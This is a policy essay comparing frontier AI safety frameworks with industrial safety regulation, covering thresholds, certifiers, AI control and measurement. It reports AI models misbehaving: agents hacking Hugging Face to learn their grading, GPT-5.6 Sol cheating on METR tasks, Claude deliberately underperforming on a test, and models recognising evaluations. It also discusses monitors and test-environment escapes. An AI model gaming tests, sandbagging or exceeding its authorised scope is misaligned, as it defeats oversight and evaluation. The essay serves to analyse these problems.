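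California and ARI disagree about who should decide how to test compliance with a state standard. Suppose the standard says that a model under test must not be able to reach the internet. The verifier then decides which escape routes to try, for how long, and with what tools. Those choices determine much of what "adequate" means, and California would let private bodies make them under supervision.

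The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The fear is that people will lose track of how new models are developed, and then lose control of them. ARI asks only for confidential quarterly reports on this automation, with extra ones after a major change, partly because researchers still dispute whether automated development would speed up without limit or stall. California's disclosure rule may have to come before any cap, since officials would need a measurable quantity to limit.

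The state's two main reasons for these proposals are the absence of federal rules and dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. The first reason is also quite political, as Newsom is widely expected to run for president. The incidents are better evidence, though they support some proposals more than others. They show that companies misjudged their own containment, which supports outside testing of it, but not that a state standard would have caught the fault.

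None of the recommendations is binding, and most need legislation. Newsom had already signed a law that sets up the verification organisations. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, the two parts that need the least agreement on what makes a model safe.

### Who knows what adequate standards would say

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had left OpenAI after three and a half years, published an essay in *The Atlantic* about its safety culture. The passages quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* are about how companies should run themselves, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", although the article presents the essay as a call for regulation. Robinson's view of self-written plans is useful because he led the drafting of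 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He still thinks the company fails to take the care its work requires.

Robinson says AI companies do not know how to work like a nuclear plant, "but other people do", according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. The main objection to state standards is that those other people know how because they understand their machines. According to the online essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, such engineering assumes that engineers know exactly what the thing should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will meet, and that they can calculate from the properties of its parts that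 it will work. The bleach factory's engineers can calculate how much caustic soda a rail car of chlorine needs, but nobody can examine a model's weights and calculate what it will refuse.

Layers of protection depend on the same knowledge. The plant in Festus had several emergency valves, and corrosion disabled most of them at once. Engineers who know about corrosion can look for it. It is much harder to say how often one clever prompt would defeat both a model's training to refuse and the filter behind it. A law that demanded adequate safeguards could therefore leave officials with no test to apply. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on the core ideas for a law and no clear picture of how government supervision would work in practice.

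ARI answers that the first standards can come from what the better developers already do, without waiting for a complete science. The companies also seem to think that standards can be written. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. Khlaaf and Myers West's use of Starr suggests a further answer. If nobody knows what is adequate, the developer does not know either, yet it decides to release the model anyway. That ignorance is a reason for caution, not a reason to leave the decision with the party that profits from the release.

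The case for state-set standards is most convincing for safeguards that engineers already know how to check. Ordinary security engineering covers whether a test environment can reach the internet, who can copy the weights, and whether the company can shut down every copy it runs. The 2026 escapes were failures in this area. The case is weaker for capability thresholds and for whether a model will behave in use as it did in testing. On those, a first state standard would probably have to copy the strictest existing framework. That would stop a company from choosing a laxer one, but the strictest might still not be strict enough.

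## The view that AI needs different tools from industrial safety plans

Supporters of adapted industrial plans and supporters of state-set standards disagree about who should decide what is adequate, but both start with the company that builds the model. Other critics think this is the wrong place to start, or that industrial safety is the wrong field to learn from. Some want little AI regulation and others expect AI to become extremely dangerous, so they propose very different replacements for the plan.

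### Defences where the harm happens

Chlorine is toxic wherever it leaks, so a factory can plan for the danger in advance. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the harm from a model's output usually depends on what people do with it. Suppose a criminal finds an employee on social media, has a model write her a friendly email, and logs in with the password she gives away. A marketing department might ask for much the same email, and the model cannot distinguish the two requests. The developer must either lose honest customers by blocking such requests or help the criminal by allowing them.

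Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks take place. Mail providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can warn about fake login pages, and employers can train staff to recognise phishing. Against biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI, and point out that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not AI is involved.

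They call the wider strategy resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves. They oppose licences for building models and bans on open-weight models because these measures rely on a single point of control that will eventually fail. But they support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which make up much of the state laws. They think a published framework provides useful information but would be a poor main defence.

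*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restrictions on frontier models delay rivals by a few months at most. Controls on nuclear weapons worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent. The paper also cites fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Although anyone could download these programs, defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

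The fuzzer example is persuasive for a large software company, but less so for a school or hospital that takes months to install an update. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such places are at real risk, and they describe governments' record on resilience as "underwhelming". This is a serious weakness because their strategy depends on thousands of organisations acting well, while a safety plan depends on only a few companies doing so.

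Some outputs are dangerous in almost any setting, such as working instructions for making a pathogen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many criticisms of regulating models compelling, but also records the argument that developers can stop such outputs most efficiently. The volume of harm matters too. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law covered only how AI is used, the police would have to pursue each case, and the developer would have little duty to prevent more.

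Governments usually don't have to choose between the two, either. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that aviation rules cover the approval of a new aircraft, its maintenance, its pilots and the behaviour of passengers.

The escapes of 2026 weakened the argument more than any of these replies did. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. No criminal was involved, no sector regulator could have prevented it, and the only downstream defence was Hugging Face's own security.

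Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Such standards would look much like a safety plan, at least for work inside the company. Their position on deliberate misuse has not changed, and it remains strong for abilities that are already widely available.

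A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls their picture of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because strengthening defenders is more urgent if the technology is abnormally powerful.

### Competing private certifiers

Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that frontier developers need oversight but doubts that a central government regulator could provide it. He argues that overseeing AI will probably require skilled use of AI, and that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also underfund work it supports. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, yet the bureau lacked adequate funding and relied on outdated computer systems.

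Ball also worries that AI companies would influence the regulator, as would doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. These professions could press a single powerful agency to require that a licensed professional review whatever the AI produces. Companies might also withhold sensitive safety information from an agency that could use it against them. He acknowledges that governments can hire good people, as the British and American AI safety institutes had done.

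Ball proposes replacing plans that firms judge for themselves with private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care across the whole company, not just for its largest model. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, each with its own technical standards and methods of checking, whereas California's proposed verifiers would all test against the state's standards.

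The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Shipping has long faced this problem, because shipowners hire the private classification societies that inspect their vessels and can switch between them. The tanker *Erika* switched to the society RINA in 1998. In December 1999 it broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil, and French courts later convicted RINA over its inspection of the ship. The European Union tightened its rules on classification societies after the accident.

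Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and says that his design guards against it. But officials would have to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one, which takes much of the expertise he expects government to lack. In an industry with thousands of firms, supervising a few certifiers would still be far easier than inspecting every firm. There are so few frontier developers that supervising certifiers could be only slightly easier than inspecting the developers directly, and a certifier that lost one client might lose a large part of its income.

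The bargain also affects people who have no say in it, because someone harmed by a customer's use of the model could lose a claim against the developer. Protection from liability attracts developers only to the extent that they expect courts to hold them liable without it.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper on preparing for AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, assumes that a technology this consequential for national security will inevitably need some government oversight. If so, Ball's evidence about slow and underfunded agencies is a reason to build better ones early. His argument better supports using private bodies alongside a competent regulator than doing without one.

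### The wrong branch of engineering

Some AI safety researchers object to the industrial model because they think the dangers are of a different kind. An airliner is hard to make safe because it has a vast number of interacting parts, but engineers understand each part and can test it until it breaks. An AI system may consist of little more than one model, some tools and a filter, but nobody understands how the model works inside. Its failures also often come from deliberate effort, either by a user searching for a way around the safeguards or, in the worst case, by the model itself working against the people running it.

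Engineers can estimate how often several layers of protection will all fail by multiplying their failure rates, provided the failures are independent. If a gas detector at the bleach factory fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and so does the shut-off valve, both will fail in about one of every 10,000 leaks. This calculation does not work for a model's training and its filter, because a person who finds one prompt that defeats both can use it every time and post it online.

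On this view, a better comparison is the way a bank or an intelligence agency limits the damage that a dishonest employee could do. AI researchers call the equivalent approach AI control. The developer assumes that the model may be hostile and puts restrictions and checks around it. For example, the developer limits the files and networks the model can reach, has a weaker but more trusted model check its actions, and sends suspicious ones to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. To test the checks, a team plays the part of the hostile model and tries to cause harm, and the developer counts how often it succeeds. The value of this test depends on the team's skill, and a future model may think of attacks that the team did not.

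Safety engineers can fairly reply that the older industries also face attackers. American nuclear plants must be able to repel an armed raid, and the regulator stages mock attacks on them every few years. But these exercises are separate from the analysis of reactor accidents, which suggests that the nuclear industry also thinks deliberate attacks need their own methods.

The other reply is that not all safety engineering depends on failure rates for understood parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method that treats safety as a matter of keeping control over a whole system, including its staff and management, and that can also be used for security. Analysts draw the chain of control and ask, for each command, what would happen if it never came, came when it should not, came too late or stopped too soon. In a training run, for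 example, the command to stop the run might come too late because the engineer on duty sees only the final score and not what the agents are doing on the network. An analyst could spot this without understanding the model's internals. But the method does not estimate how likely the model is to need stopping, so it cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust reliability figures for AI safeguards and to make simulated attacks a central part of the evidence. It is a weaker reason to give up written plans, since a developer could report the results of a control exercise in its plan. The harder disagreement is about what to do if no developer can make a convincing argument that a very capable model is safe. Requiring such an argument would then amount to a ban, which some researchers think makes the requirement unworkable and others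 think is the best reason to impose it.

### What regulation did to nuclear power

People who oppose official approval for AI models often point to nuclear power, where they say regulation made a useful technology too expensive to build. In his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that stricter rules had quadrupled the cost of an American plant, on top of inflation. He wrote that between the early and late 1970s the rules raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 per cent and the length of piping by half. Requirements also changed during construction, so crews had to redo finished work while interest on the loans accumulated.

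Regulation cannot explain the whole decline. Orders for American reactors fell from dozens a year to a handful by 1975, well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident brought a new wave of rules. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and borrowing had become expensive. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the soft costs may come from regulation, though, since inspections and paperwork need staff.

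Comparisons between countries also suggest that official approval need not make nuclear plants expensive. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) compared construction costs in seven countries and found that they rose steeply in the United States, rose more gently in France, and fell in South Korea, which also licensed its reactors. The Korean utility repeatedly built similar designs. The study's figures exclude interest, however, so they understate the cost of delays. Low costs were not proof of good safety practice either. In 2012 and 2013, South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts.

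Narayanan and Kapoor mention a different cause, which is that people living near nuclear plants would bear the harm from an accident, and in many countries this led to a public backlash that held the industry back. If that is right, weak safety rules can also damage an industry by losing the public's trust. In aviation, by comparison, flying became cheaper and safer even though regulators had to approve each new type of aircraft.

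The nuclear evidence has little bearing on current AI laws, which require no approval and cost a large developer little. It is more relevant to a regime like the one ARI proposes, whose requirements would keep rising. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that limits when it can order changes to existing plants. With some exceptions, it must first show that a change would improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify the cost. An AI regulator could adopt a similar test once it could estimate how much each new safeguard helps.

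## Measuring a hazard before it does harm

Nobody can say how much a safeguard helps without some measure of the danger it reduces. Older industries usually use a hazard proxy, such as the weight of chlorine at a bleach factory, which an inspector can check years before anyone gets hurt. Capability thresholds serve the same purpose in frontier safety frameworks, but they work less well, and how much less depends on the danger.

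### Tonnes, degrees and core damage

The Seveso Directive requires sites with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine to have an accident prevention policy, and those with at least 25 tonnes to produce a full safety report. A full rail car carries about 80 tonnes. Toxicologists know what concentration of chlorine kills, and engineers can estimate how far a cloud of a given size will drift, so the link between tonnage and harm is clear. Anyone can check the amount from delivery records or the gauge on the tank. Tonnage doesn't reflect how well the firm maintains the tank or how many people live nearby, but this matters little because the directive uses tonnage only to decide which sites have to do more.

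Food plans use a measure that is closer to the harm. The UK's Food Standards Agency advises keeping the centre of the food at 70°C for two minutes, which cuts the number of *Listeria* bacteria about a millionfold. Microbiologists have measured how much faster bacteria die as the temperature rises, so they know that 30 seconds at 75°C has the same effect. A cook and an inspector can measure the same pie and get the same temperature, and measuring it does not change how the pie cooks.

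Engineers calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown, which they call the core damage frequency, because no instrument can measure it. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. If all its emergency generators fail in one of every 1,000 such events, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, this chain of events damages the core about once in 200,000 years. The engineers do the same for every other chain they can think of and add up the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one core damage event per 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark. A large release of radiation from a reactor usually starts with core damage, though the containment building may still protect the public. Another team can redo the calculation from the plant's drawings, maintenance records and test results.

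These proxies have a known link to harm, outsiders can check them, and the hazard doesn't change during the check. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and reports that governments also commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in those industries.

### Thresholds that describe abilities

Frontier developers define their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all watch for AI that speeds up AI research, but their thresholds differ. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the Critical level by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to a substantial acceleration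 over historical rates but gives no figure.

To check any of these, someone has to know how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. Anthropic's experience shows how hard that is. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. In the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one covers a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company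 also admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always promptly noticed when its development sped up and that it might miss this again.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is more concrete. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

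### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI was worried that some of the answers had been in the training data. It therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra broke in far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

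Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

Hacking tests give unusually good evidence for an AI threshold, because other people can run an exploit and see whether it works. For example, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that a specialist OpenAI model had found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had classed them as highly severe. But a successful attack proves only that a model has the ability, and a failed one may mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Hacking tests are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

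The decision still took judgement, because the threshold refers to many critical systems and OpenAI's examples were a browser and an operating system. OpenAI decided that these were enough. Because that decision brought costly safeguards and delays, it is more credible than a finding that the model was harmless would have been.

Critical is the top level, so the rating cannot distinguish between the models that reach it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated Terra Critical, though it costs a tenth as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as Astra and went to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialist model, went only to a few vetted customers. Seveso also has only two tiers, but the authorities can still see whether a site holds 30 tonnes or 3,000. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its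 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. The April 2025 version still applied to Terra in late October.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, the testing nonprofit, has the best-known measure of how much work a model can do on its own. Its testers give a model more than 100 software tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. They estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time, and call this the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

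When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
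|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Under the usual rule, Sol was about level with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

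The right scoring rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can do a researcher's job should probably count cheating as failure, since a researcher who copies the answer has not solved the problem. Someone worried about hacking should treat the same attempt as a warning, because the model found a weakness in a system and used it. This difficulty doesn't arise with the thermometer in the pie, because everyone who uses it wants to know the same thing.

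METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. The measure has also become less precise as models have improved. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350.

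### Help for novices in a laboratory

OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and Anthropic has used a similar criterion. The direct way to check is to give novices a model and see what they can do with it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants had to work out, without instructions, how to do a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

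Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. They were less useful for copying and assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

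Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with AI making novices a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

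A company cannot tell from this trial whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, partly because there is no consensus on how much help that is. The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but only 7 per cent did. With so few successes, they calculate that a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. By a standard calculation, a trial would need 600 to 700 participants to detect a doubling four times out of five.

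The result is also not a worst case, because the models were from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do. Its firmest lesson is that written tests can be a poor guide to how much a model helps in the laboratory. Models were already beating experts on biology questions, yet they gave novices at the bench little measurable help. A developer that relied on the written tests alone would probably have overestimated the danger in 2025. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but a company that knows its test exaggerates may start to discount the warnings.

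### Counting computation instead

Measuring the computation used in training avoids many of these problems. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will need. An auditor could check the figure against chip records, and the model cannot influence the count. This is why the American and European laws use the amount of computation as their trigger.

Training computation is a weaker measure of hazard than the quantity of a chemical, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. Ten tonnes of chlorine will be as poisonous in ten years as they are now. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer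 could match it with an eighth as many. That is far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

Legislators can lower a training compute threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it, and any fixed threshold also doesn't account for gains from letting a model work longer on each answer. Training compute can still determine who has to write a plan, as tonnage does under the Seveso Directive, but it cannot show which safeguards a particular model needs.

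At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different common measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare how well their models predict text they have not trained on. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Testers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average this over the whole text to get the log-perplexity. Lower is better. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45.

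Pachocki argues that new abilities mostly come from progress on this score, and that it will stay informative after models outgrow today's benchmarks. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out the weaknesses he lists. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score. Nobody knows how low the score can go. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

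The history of OpenAI's own models is evidence against relying on the score alone. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because the progress came from later stages of training. More worryingly, Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

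Developers could still use the perplexity score as an alarm, stopping to examine a model when it reaches a set limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose something close to this in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would combine perplexity with other tests, and would let developers pass the first limit only if they could show that people can still monitor the models. But Pachocki named no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

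### Tests that models recognise

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Nuclear inspectors likewise watch for staff who prepare a pump or generator just before its test. An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody has arranged for it to, as people did in these cases.

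Apollo Research, a testing organisation, showed in 2024 that a model could deliberately do badly on a test. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model's accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. The experiment was artificial, since the documents gave the model a motive to score low. But METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Pachocki expects models to become better at telling when someone is evaluating them.

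This makes good results hard to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI built tests that offered a model a similar chance to attack the systems around its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests simulating that evaluation, and Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. That may well be right, because OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests would also have scored zero.

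METR finds some comfort in Sol's bad behaviour because the model cheated openly and OpenAI caught it, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring works. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. The possibility of hidden misbehaviour also weakens the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, since these rest on tests of a finished model.

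Staff can check a silent gas detector by holding a canister of gas to it and seeing whether it responds. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The exercise shows that good access can allow auditors to find a hidden objective even when they can't rely on what the model says, at least if the people who planted it did not try very hard to defeat the search.

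After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the European Union began to require tests on the road. AI developers can also watch models in ordinary use, and METR credits OpenAI with finding relevant incidents that way. Such monitoring works for misbehaviour that happens often enough to catch early, but it helps much less with a model that behaves well until a single high-stakes occasion.

### Safeguards when nobody can rule the danger out

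Developers mainly deal with weak measurement by treating a threshold as reached if they cannot show otherwise. Similarly, if an oven's thermometer fails during a batch, food manufacturers treat the food as undercooked and cook it again or throw it away. Anthropic applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse without having established that the model needed them.

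OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had confirmed the hazard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, a very capable hacking model would have been under weaker controls for most of August.

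This is the best feature of current practice, because it makes the developer take precautions when it is uncertain. But the developer also decides when it can no longer rule the danger out. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until suitable safeguards have been specified, and the company did pause some training. By the time it made the designation, however, it had written new security requirements and restarted its large training run. This sequence was consistent with the framework, and the precautions were real, but OpenAI controlled the timing of both the designation and the restart.

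The rule also becomes less useful after the first model crosses the line. No developer is likely to rule out the Critical level for a stronger successor, so it must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is no easier to measure. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent. The framework sets no pass mark for such a test, and a refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts does not show how long a determined attacker would need to find one that works. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards as a whole, including filters and account checks, reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

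### Industrial estimates are uncertain too

Supporters of capability thresholds can fairly answer that the industrial figures are less certain than they look. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of five nuclear plants. It estimated the yearly chance of core damage from faults inside the Surry plant in Virginia at about 7 to 130 in a million, a nearly twentyfold range. The interval around METR's lowest figure for Sol is only eightfold. The study's average estimate of the chance of core damage from earthquakes at Surry differed almost fivefold depending on which of two groups' forecasts of ground shaking the analysts used, much as METR's result depends on how it scores cheating.

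A wide interval is therefore no reason to discard a measure. The nuclear estimate is still more useful than a time horizon, because engineers can break it into components. If two teams disagree, they can find the pump or the earthquake forecast that accounts for the difference and collect more data on it. The commission also uses such estimates to compare different states of a plant, for example when deciding whether a pump can stay out of service for longer. An error that affects both calculations matters less to the comparison than to either estimate alone.

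AI developers could put more weight on comparisons as well. OpenAI got its strongest evidence about Astra this way, by running Astra and Sol on the same recent flaws and counting the break-ins. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues could include an older model alongside a new one, which would show whether novices are getting more help, even if nobody agrees how much is too much. But a comparison would mislead if the newer model was also better at recognising that it was being tested.

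## Regulating without a record of accidents

Engineers can check an estimate of how often a pump fails against records of past failures, but AI developers have few failures to check against. Some critics think this invalidates the whole comparison, because the older safety rules came out of decades of accidents that AI has not had. Much of the history supports them. Britain's offshore regime followed the Piper Alpha fire, and the Seveso Directive and the shipping code also followed disasters. But American officials began to regulate nuclear power before the country had any commercial plants, so their choices show what a regulator can do with almost no record.

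### Seventeen miles of empty land

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both ran reactors and regulated them, set up a committee of outside experts to review reactor safety. The physicist Edward Teller led it. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history of nuclear risk assessment, gives the formula that the committee proposed for keeping people away from a reactor:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

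The Hanford B reactor in Washington state, which made plutonium for weapons, ran at 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts. A hundredth of the square root of that is five, so the reactor needed five miles of empty land in every direction. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. The same formula would require 17.3 miles, a circle of about 940 square miles, or about three times the land area of New York City.

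The committee explained that it could not recommend that anyone live closer "in our present state of knowledge". The rule also suited what the experts knew, because it required only an estimate of the harm an accident would do. According to Bartel, they thought they could estimate that roughly, but their attempts to calculate the probability of an accident were hopeless. AI regulators are worse off, because nobody can say how much damage a model would do if its safeguards failed.

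The rule did not last. The circles around Hanford extended past the edge of the government's land. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices. The company never found any, but the reactors kept running because the country wanted plutonium.

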